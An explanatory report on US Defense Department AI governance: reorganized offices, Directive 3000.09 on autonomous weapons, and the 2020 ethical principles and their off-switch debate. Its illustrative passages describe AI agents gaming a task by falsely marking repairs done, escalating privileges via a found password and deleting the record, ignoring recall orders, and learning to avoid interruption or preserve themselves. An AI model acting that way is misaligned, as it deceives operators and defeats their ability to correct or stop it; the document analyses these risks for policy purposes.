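# How the US Defense Department defines AI risk: reliability, assurance and the question of AI escaping control

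## Who decides about AI in the Pentagon, and what do they mean by risk?

The US Department of Defense runs the American armed forces from its headquarters, the Pentagon. It defines artificial intelligence (AI) broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. By February 2026 its various parts had reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. One is Maven, a project started in 2017 that picks out objects in images and video. Others include software that recognizes targets and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

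The Defense Department's AI policies concentrate on two kinds of risk. A system may fail to do its job, as when a weapon hits something its operators never meant to hit. Or an adversary may gain an advantage, by fielding better AI or by attacking the AI that American forces depend on. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, also worry that an AI system might act against the intentions of the people running it, in ways they cannot detect or stop. The department's rules address this risk only very briefly, and people still disagree about whether they should cover it more fully. To follow that dispute, readers need to know which offices write the rules and what those offices mean by a few ordinary words.

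An executive order of September 2025 gave the Defense Department the secondary title "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A formal change of name would need an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Many documents from 2026 use the new title, but both names refer to the same organization.

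### The offices

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the department opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, buys technology from commercial companies, many of which would not otherwise sell to the military. For a time its director reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials reportedly said this arrangement had "impeded its influence". In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the director to report to the Secretary of Defense "without intervening authority". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth put the unit back among the under secretary's organizations. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes the unit as "operationally aligned", which is hard to reconcile with the direct reporting line Congress had required.

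The department gave AI its own office in June 2018, when it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The center reported to the Chief Information Officer, who oversees the department's computers and networks, and its job was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Some of its early missions had little to do with combat, including disaster relief, the health of service members and predicting when equipment would need repair.

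In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the center in 2022. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. Hicks later said the shorter reporting line was meant to create an "empowered" office. The CDAO took charge of strategy and policy for data and AI, and of removing obstacles to their use.

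The CDAO also oversees what the department calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department also wanted this work to speed up the adoption of AI. According to GAO, it argued in a 2022 plan that trust would overcome people's hesitation about using the technology. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies do most of the work with their own people. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that the CDAO was overdue with its AI policy and with the plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delay had left other offices unsure what the CDAO was responsible for, and had caused confusion between it and the Chief Information Officer.

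On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. Feinberg wanted one official to oversee AI strategy, development and use so that new systems would reach the forces faster. The Congressional Research Service describes the move as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran the Joint AI Center, thought the troops would conclude that AI "isn't a priority." Supporters replied that the move connected laboratory research with battlefield use.

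Shanahan's reading of indifference looks weaker after January 2026, when Hegseth put the same under secretary, Emil Michael, in charge of most of the department's innovation offices and issued a new strategy for speeding up military AI. By then Shanahan had a different complaint. He told Breaking Defense that the new structure blurred the lines between the technology chief, DIU and the CDAO, and he predicted "friction ahead". Mike Groen, who ran the Joint AI Center after Shanahan, agreed and said he looked forward to the department writing code instead of organization charts.

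On November 13, 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The new name is misleading, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical future systems that exceed human intelligence, whereas here it means the same as "AI". On September 29 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office got a logo and a new web address. Its programs, solicitations and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relays the department's announcement.

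The office's website once named a range of officials but now names only Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, and Andy Mapes, the deputy. When Vincent asked who directs the Maven Smart System, the command software that grew into the Pentagon's flagship AI platform, spokespeople would not confirm a name. An anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. The renaming did not change American rules on AI, but the website that came with it makes it harder for outsiders to find out who applies them.

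Two more offices are involved when the system is a weapon. The policy office, led by the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, oversees the rules on autonomy in weapons, chiefly Directive 3000.09, and receives requests to develop or field new autonomous weapons. The operational test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to defeat them.

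The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the testing of autonomous weapons during development, and the CDAO to issue guidance on how to test the AI inside them. Since the move of August 2025, both jobs have fallen under one official, who also has orders to deliver AI faster. This may well make the tests more consistent. It also makes the operational test office more important, as the main tester outside that chain of command.

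Hegseth wants to gather the military's scattered drone programs under a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become another center of power. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Owen West, the director of DIU, has taken leave from that post to set up the command and answers directly to Hegseth while doing so. West's team plans to have an initial version of the command running by October 1, 2027, but it needs legislation from Congress to become a full combatant command. Its approved mission focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in quantity.

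### The vocabulary

Engineers call a system reliable when it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Drone software might find enemy tanks almost every time in a desert but miss half of them in snow, so calling it "reliable" means little without stating where, when and against whom it is used.

Assurance is the evidence, and the procedures for gathering it, that justify confidence that a system will behave as required. Reliability is a property of the system itself, so a drone may be reliable before anyone has tested it, but commanders don't yet have good grounds for relying on it. Extensive test reports can also create confidence in a drone that is unreliable. In 2026 the department broadened the term "assurance" to include protection against interference by vendors and adversaries.

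Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, the department's formal process for measuring how a system performs. Developmental testing comes first, while engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. Operational testing follows, under conditions as close to real use as the testers can manage. Two other checks run alongside these tests. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it suits its real use. If the specification assumes clear weather, the tank-finding software can pass verification and still fail validation because it doesn't work in fog.

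Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or operators intended. Suppose an air base assigns an AI agent to reduce its backlog of repair requests. The agent discovers that it can mark requests as complete without anyone doing the repairs, and it clears the backlog that way. Nothing in the software has broken, and the agent would get full marks on a test that counted only open requests, but it is pursuing a short list of requests when its operators wanted working aircraft.

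This is why it helps to distinguish misalignment from malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use the term "pure malfunctions" for breakdowns that involve no misalignment. They think that either kind of fault could cause a serious loss of control, and that pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely. The second point would be familiar to military testers, because complicated machines break and the department has long experience of designing for it.

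### Two things called "loss of control"

Discussions between defense officials and AI safety researchers can go wrong at exactly this phrase, because each side has a settled use for it.

An enemy hacker could break into the radio link of an armed drone, lock out its crew and turn it on American troops. The Americans would have lost control of the drone to an outsider, but its software might still be working perfectly as it carried out the hacker's commands.

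An AI agent might order supplies for a base under a spending limit that its operators have forbidden it to change. If the limit blocks an order, the agent might find an administrator's password in an old file, raise the limit and delete the record of the change. The agent has then escaped its operators' control on a small scale, with no outsider involved, by acting against their intentions in a way they could not see. AI safety researchers usually mean this, or a much worse version of it, when they say "loss of control".

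The two problems call for partly different defenses. Encryption and tamper-proof hardware keep the hacker out of the drone, but they do little about an agent that its operators have already put inside the network. Other precautions help with both. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which is an old rule in computer security. A base that followed this rule would not have left an administrator's password within reach of the hacker or the agent.

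Defense documents have long treated loss of control mainly as a threat from outsiders. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Elsewhere the 2012 text uses only "loss of control of the system". This is probably an abbreviation rather than a broader term that also covers a weapon escaping control on its own, because in the part on testing it comes with a reference back to the paragraph about unauthorized parties.

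In 2023 the department dropped the phrase. The new directive refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which covers jamming a weapon as well as seizing it but still requires an outsider. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticized the deletion, adding that the United States had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings. The clinic was concerned with human control over the use of force, an older debate that overlaps with the one about AI systems escaping their operators but has its own arguments.

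AI safety researchers also define loss of control inconsistently. Stix and colleagues found that existing definitions disagree about how capable an AI system must be before anyone can lose control of it, and about whether people could ever regain control. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; the supply agent would belong here. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most of the debate is about takeovers by capable, misaligned AI. They prefer to define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could lose that ability through disruption by quite modest systems, even if no AI gained control of anything.

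Some members of Congress have adopted the safety researchers' meaning. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines loss of control to include an AI system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely this is, rather than the Defense Department, which may one day have more AI systems in dangerous places than any other agency.

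The department has included the risk of a hijacked drone in its policy since 2012, in varying wording, but has said little there about AI agents that evade their restrictions. Two requirements in the 2023 directive come close to covering such agents. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", and under a principle dating from 2020, people must be able to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. Neither requirement mentions a system that hides such behavior or acts to keep itself running.

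## What failure is Directive 3000.09 written to prevent?

Directive 3000.09 exists mainly to stop weapons from attacking targets that nobody meant them to attack. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed a longer one in January 2023. The stated purpose of both is to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely to fail in ways that could lead to "unintended engagements", and to limit the harm if they do. Both versions set requirements for the people who build, test, buy and use these weapons, without banning any kind of weapon.

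The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on the weapons. Lawfare called the update "an important step forward" but thought its substance was much the same as before. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change, and considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers of autonomous weapons. A close comparison of the two texts does show several small changes that matter, mostly in the definitions.

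### Unintended engagements

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) allow. A drone that destroys the right tank could still cause an unintended engagement if it also destroys the apartment building next to it. The Department of Defense's 2012 definition required the force to result in damage, but the department dropped that condition in 2023, so a missile that chases a friendly aircraft and misses now counts too.

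The directive defines a failure as a real or perceived loss of function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It lists many possible causes. People may make mistakes or misread what the machine is doing. Parts may malfunction, radio links may drop, and the code may contain errors. An enemy may hack the weapon, tamper with its supply chain, jam it, or fool it with false signals and decoys. Something unforeseen may also happen on the battlefield. About half of the listed causes are enemy actions, as one would expect for equipment that has to work under attack.

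The list is open-ended, so it could cover a weapon whose AI learned the wrong goal during training, provided that the weapon then attacked the wrong people. Officials could reject such a weapon without using the word "misalignment", but they would be judging it by what it hit. The list does not mention software that works properly while pursuing a goal its developers did not want.

In 2023 the department added a sentence to Directive 3000.09 that defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The department added it to rule out weapons that avoid hitting the wrong target only because they never fire. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees how minimum thresholds are set.

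In 2023 the department also became more modest about what testing and training can achieve. The 2012 text required them to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will. The new wording is more honest, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. But a great deal now depends on how much confidence the officials in charge consider sufficient.

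The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It remains autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though it may do nearly everything else itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones and determining when to fire. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous because crews launch them so that the chosen target is probably the only one the missile will detect.

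The same machine can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how the military means to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another, and might qualify as autonomous based on their abilities alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice.

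In June 2026 a defense official misstated the directive's position on human involvement, telling the news site NOTUS for its *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive contains no such requirement. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

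Neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The 2023 text also drops the word "human" before "operator" in several places, but the glossary in both versions defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't let a machine fill that role.

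### From proposal to battlefield

Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a stretch of front line, finds enemy artillery and attacks it without a person confirming the target. Under the 2023 directive, the Army would need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and approval again from three senior officials before the drone reaches the troops.

The first panel consists of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. They mostly examine designs and plans. The drone's design must let commanders exercise judgment over its use and must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The drone must finish its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for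 instructions. The 2012 version did not mention the area. The officials also review the plans for testing, the protections against tampering and hacking, and a preliminary opinion from the department's lawyers.

Engineers then build the drone and put it through verification and validation, followed by developmental and operational testing. The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and tries to defeat the weapon. Testers must attack the drone's software as hackers would, show that its AI is robust, and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data.

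Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version of the directive described this as behavior "resulting from the effects of complex operational environments", but the 2023 version leaves out those words. Testers now have to look for unexpected behavior with any cause, which could include the AI model itself as well as the weather or the enemy, though the directive does not tell them how.

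For the review before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, replaces the research under secretary on the panel. This has become a useful safeguard since the reorganizations of 2025 and 2026, because the research under secretary, who has orders to deliver AI faster, has no vote on whether the finished weapon is ready. By this stage, testers must have assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions, its controls must make sense to a trained operator, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Lawyers also give a final opinion.

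Once the drone is in service, the Army has to monitor for changes in the drone or its surroundings that call for more testing, and retest the software after updates to make sure the safety features still work. If the drone's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from what the officials approved, the Army has to go back to them. The directive does not define "substantially", which matters a great deal for software that changes every few weeks.

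Many weapons never go before the panels. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for choosing their own targets. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too sudden or numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the weapons target equipment, not people. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment are exempt as well. All of these weapons still need testing and a legal review.

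The remaining way around the panels is a waiver, which any official who sits on them can request from the deputy secretary in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version drops the 2012 version's ban on waiving the legal review. This probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the military services to have lawyers review these weapons. The waiver doesn't cover the section on testing either, but a weapon could still reach the front without senior officials having checked that the tests went well.

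It is hard to find out how often any of this happens. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Congress, however, has required the department to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

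### Control over the weapon and control over the target

The 2012 directive paired unintended engagements with a second danger, the loss of a weapon to "unauthorized parties". Its shorter phrase, "loss of control of the system", seems to refer to the same danger. The acquisition chief had to oversee tests for failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system". The operational test director had to evaluate weapons for nearly the same failures, but the wording of that duty added "to unauthorized parties". If the directive had meant one official to watch for a wider danger than the other, it would probably have explained why.

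The directive uses "control" in a different sense in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where an operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. The department retained this requirement in 2023. The directive thus covers both who holds the weapon and who chooses what it attacks.

A weapon that worked against its own operators would fit neither idea very well. If it fired on American troops, the result would clearly be an unintended engagement. If it instead ignored an order to return to base and circled harmlessly until its fuel ran out, it would have failed to perform as intended, and its operators could say that the deactivation procedure had not worked. But since 2023 the directive has measured success in minimizing failure by unintended engagements. The flight involved none, so it would not count against the weapon on that measure, though AI safety researchers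 would consider it a serious warning.

### AI agents on networks

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. In 2023 the department added an exclusion for systems that are not weapons. Some of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an unguided bomb makes no decisions to review. The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities matters much more now that AI agents can navigate computer networks on their own.

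An AI agent that the department sent into an enemy's air-defense network could explore it, decide which computers matter and disable them, with nobody approving each step. A drone that chose and bombed the network's radar stations would need senior officials' approval twice. The directive requires no approval for the agent, although it may be harder to supervise than the drone and could spread to computers that have nothing to do with the war.

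The directive also doesn't cover agents that do office work, such as the supply agent from the previous section that raised its own spending limit. That agent carries no weapon and runs on no armed platform. Such agents are still subject to the department's general AI principles and cybersecurity rules, but not to the directive's procedures, such as the two reviews and the testing for emergent behavior.

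Drawing the line here was reasonable in 2012, because the drafters were worried about machines that kill people by mistake, and software that managed supplies or defended a network was unlikely to do that. But AI agents are most likely to escape their operators' control on networks, where they can find passwords, copy files and alter records, and so have much more opportunity than a missile in flight.

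### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq show the kind of failure the directive might have prevented. The Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and launches missiles to destroy them. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

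A British board of inquiry later found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The designers had made the software's criteria broad enough to cover many different missiles from around the world, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The battery sent the jet an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and poor communications with their headquarters. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired.

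In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that crews ran the system largely on automatic and that the electronic identification equipment had worked very poorly. Training exercises had shown the identification problem before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot batteries. With so many encounters, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

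Review by the three senior officials would probably not have helped, because the Patriot falls within the exemptions. When it runs automatically under supervision, it is exempt as a defensive weapon protecting bases and troops against sudden attack. When its crew decides to fire, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, there is a good case for calling it semi-autonomous, which would also exempt it.

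The directive's testing rules would have had a better chance of preventing the Patriot failure. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong for airspace full of friendly aircraft, so this was a failure of validation. A realistic test that included a friendly jet with broken identification equipment, descending toward the battery, might well have exposed the problem. The directive also requires training operators in the limits of a system's autonomy, which these crews badly needed.

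It is less clear that the directive would have got the identification equipment fixed. Testing had already found the fault, but the people who received the results did not act on them. The review before fielding gives senior officials the power to refuse a weapon until a fault like this is repaired. If a weapon is exempt from the review, the pressure to repair it has to come from elsewhere.

### An overdue revision

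On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The new version has to fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. An annual review is a big change for a document that went more than ten years between its 2012 and 2023 versions. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave a good reason for the change when he told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be outdated six months later.

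Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine veteran, worried about the haste and sent Hegseth six questions on June 12, asking for answers by June 26 (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases that start with a bad recommendation from targeting software. He also asked what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, whether the department had briefed those countries on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for reducing harm to civilians.

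Gallego also asked whether the department had assessed a danger that combines the directive's two traditional concerns. An adversary might manipulate a hastily built American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back. His questions all concern the kinds of failure the directive was written to prevent, and none concerns an AI system that evades its operators.

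Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was calmer. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That is a fair point about friendly fire, since no commander wants a weapon that might attack their own troops. It is less reassuring for civilians in other countries, who have no say in what the military buys. Horowitz thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

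The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* borrows the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The department can rewrite its directive at any time but would need Congress to change a statute.

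Debate outside the government has been mostly about definitions. Just Security wants the department to explain what it means by a "specific target group", since a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a whole group that an operator has selected. The 2023 text partly answers this by counting a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model, as a group. But the tanks in a formation might scatter before a swarm of drones sent to attack them arrives. If the drones then search for the scattered tanks, software decides which ones belonged to the original group. Under a broad reading of the term, the military could treat such a swarm as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.

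*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that people read the directive as if it were only about drones and missiles, when the important decisions are moving into the software that commands them. Such software can combine reports from many sensors, assign targets and determine when to strike. The paper proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs on a distant computer.

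The directive's existing text may already cover an AI agent that picks the targets for a group of armed drones. An operator has to be a person, so in that case no operator has selected the targets. The drones are then working as autonomous weapons, and the directive forbids commanders to use them that way without the proper approval. Saying so explicitly would still be useful, because an official who approved the drones as semi-autonomous might never learn that an agent had taken over the targeting. Bondar and Mande weaken their case by adding that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that decides which artillery unit gets the next truckload of shells might qualify, and three senior officials could not review every program of that sort.

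Even their main proposal would leave out software that recommends targets for a person to approve. During the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. More testing of a weapon would not prevent unintended deaths when the weapon hits the building its operators chose. A House subcommittee has called for controls on AI used in planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those controls might help more in such cases than a new definition of autonomous weapons.

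No revised directive had appeared in public by December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest one outsiders can read. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. Vincent's December 2 report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command lists the project's deadlines for the coming weeks without mentioning a new directive, though a memo about setting up a headquarters might not mention one anyway. The department may have finished a draft without releasing it. By law, it must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons, so some members may see a new version before the public does.

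## How did ethical principles become engineering requirements?

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but much of the military's AI does other work. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for all of its AI, both combat and non-combat: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Over the next two years, several offices worked out what a project manager would have to do to follow them. The offices made good progress on performance, data and accountability, but much less on a concern that an adviser raised the day the principles came up for a vote, that AI systems find ways around their rules and sometimes act to preserve themselves.

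### The argument over an off switch

The principles grew out of a protest at Google. In 2018 some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Pentagon's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers from technology companies and universities, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the board.

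The board spent 15 months developing the principles. It consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise and a classified session to find their weaknesses. It cut its initial 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

When the Defense Innovation Board met to vote on October 31, 2019, its deliberations focused on the "off switch question", according to its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behaved in unintended ways. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, wanted a plainer rule that every military AI system should have a reliable means of "deactivation by a human", Defense Daily (2019) reported. Hillis said that the AI systems he had built were good at discovering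 "very tricky ways around the rules". He added that some of their behavior was "kind of self-preserving" and could diverge from what the designer wanted, which he considered one of the most dangerous things about AI.

Hillis was describing something close to what AI safety researchers now call loss of control. Schmidt proposed a compromise: either a person or an automatic system could switch the AI off. The board added the words "human or automated" to the draft and approved all five principles with no votes against. Hillis got less than he had asked for, because the new wording allowed a system that only another machine could switch off. Michael McQuade, who presented the principles to the board, told reporters that deactivating the system mattered more than who did it.

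Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, explained how an automatic switch might work. Engineers would decide what the software must never do, then install separate hardware or a dedicated processor to prevent it. Testers can check such a device fairly easily by making the software attempt the forbidden action. But the engineers have to anticipate that action, and Hillis complained that AI systems do things their designers fail to predict. Medin acknowledged that the problem gets harder in cyber operations, where it is hard to limit how far a system's effects spread.

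The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* did not require a complete off switch for AI systems. A footnote in the supporting document explains that the military already has equipment that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI might constrain it. The footnote adds that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". The comparison with existing equipment works well for a missile, which is in the air for minutes, but less well for an AI agent that might run on a network for months.

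The supporting document also considers how to interrupt AI systems that learn by trial and error, collecting a numerical reward when they do well. If operators keep interrupting such a system, it may collect less reward and learn to avoid whatever leads to interruptions. The board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning agents can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. It recommended designing military systems for safe interruption "where appropriate", and it wanted developers to consider failures that arise when a system modifies itself. It also listed a wrongly specified goal among the problems that might make a system unreliable, though it didn't use the word "misalignment" there. The board thought engineers could work on this problem.

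Its advice on how much testing to do was less far-sighted. The board suggested matching assurance to the stakes, so a system that put nobody's life, well-being or property at risk might need "less or even no assurance". Testers are scarce, and examining a scheduling program as closely as a missile would waste their time. But an office agent with a harmless-looking task can still be dangerous if it has access to passwords and records.

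### From the board's wording to the department's

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, after the department's lawyers had revised them. Under "reliable", the main text of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* had called for testing the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems. The adopted version, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". An effective system does its job, while a robust one keeps doing it when conditions change or an enemy feeds it misleading data. Effectiveness is easier to measure, but a system that scores well on a test range may not be robust in a war.

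The department kept the most practical part of this principle. Every AI system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing must continue within those uses for as long as the system is in service. A program manager can check whether a document lists the uses and whether anyone has tested the system for each one. The requirement suits software that finds tanks better than it suits a general-purpose chatbot, whose users will keep thinking of new tasks.

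The "governable" principle lost more. The adopted text requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It no longer includes "human or automated", so it is almost the same as the draft that Hillis had found too vague. The lawyers also removed "escalatory", which the board had used to draw attention to AI that might make a crisis worse. "Unintended behavior" still covers escalation, but a tester reading the principle would no longer be reminded to look for it.

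Shanahan, at the Joint AI Center, said that lawyers had made most of the changes and had kept "the spirit and intent" of the proposal, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him explaining "governable" to mean that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. That is a reasonable reading, and anyone can test a switch by pressing it. But Hillis was worried about systems that find a way around the switch, and pressing it once in a laboratory wouldn't reveal much about whether a system could do that.

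The lawyers' changes weakened some of the other principles and extended another. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development and use, but the department dropped that word. It also promised to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had said "avoid". The board had asked only that technical experts understand how the department's AI works, while the adopted principle on traceability covers all "relevant personnel", which Shanahan pointed out went further than the board had. This should help the officers who use AI systems, most of whom are not technical experts.

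A Senate panel has approved rules that would be more specific about the off switch. They would require the systems they cover to have "methods for intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes the rules, Hillis will get much of what he wanted, at least for autonomous weapons.

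### Testers, contracts and tenets

Principles this short do not tell anyone what to do day to day. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, welcomed the board's proposal in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) but thought the real challenge would be carrying it out. That would take leadership from the Joint AI Center, the support of senior officers and more technical experts than the department had.

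The department put the Joint AI Center in charge of coordination. The center hired an AI ethicist, ran a pilot course to train "Responsible AI Champions", and built up a test and evaluation team under Jane Pinelis, a statistician. In early 2021 it also arranged for offices across the department to buy AI testing from a list of 79 companies, with a ceiling of $249 million, so that offices that had never tested a machine-learning model could hire a company that had. This helped a lot with the "reliable" principle, which already included testing. It helped less with "governable", because the companies could test only for problems they were asked to look for.

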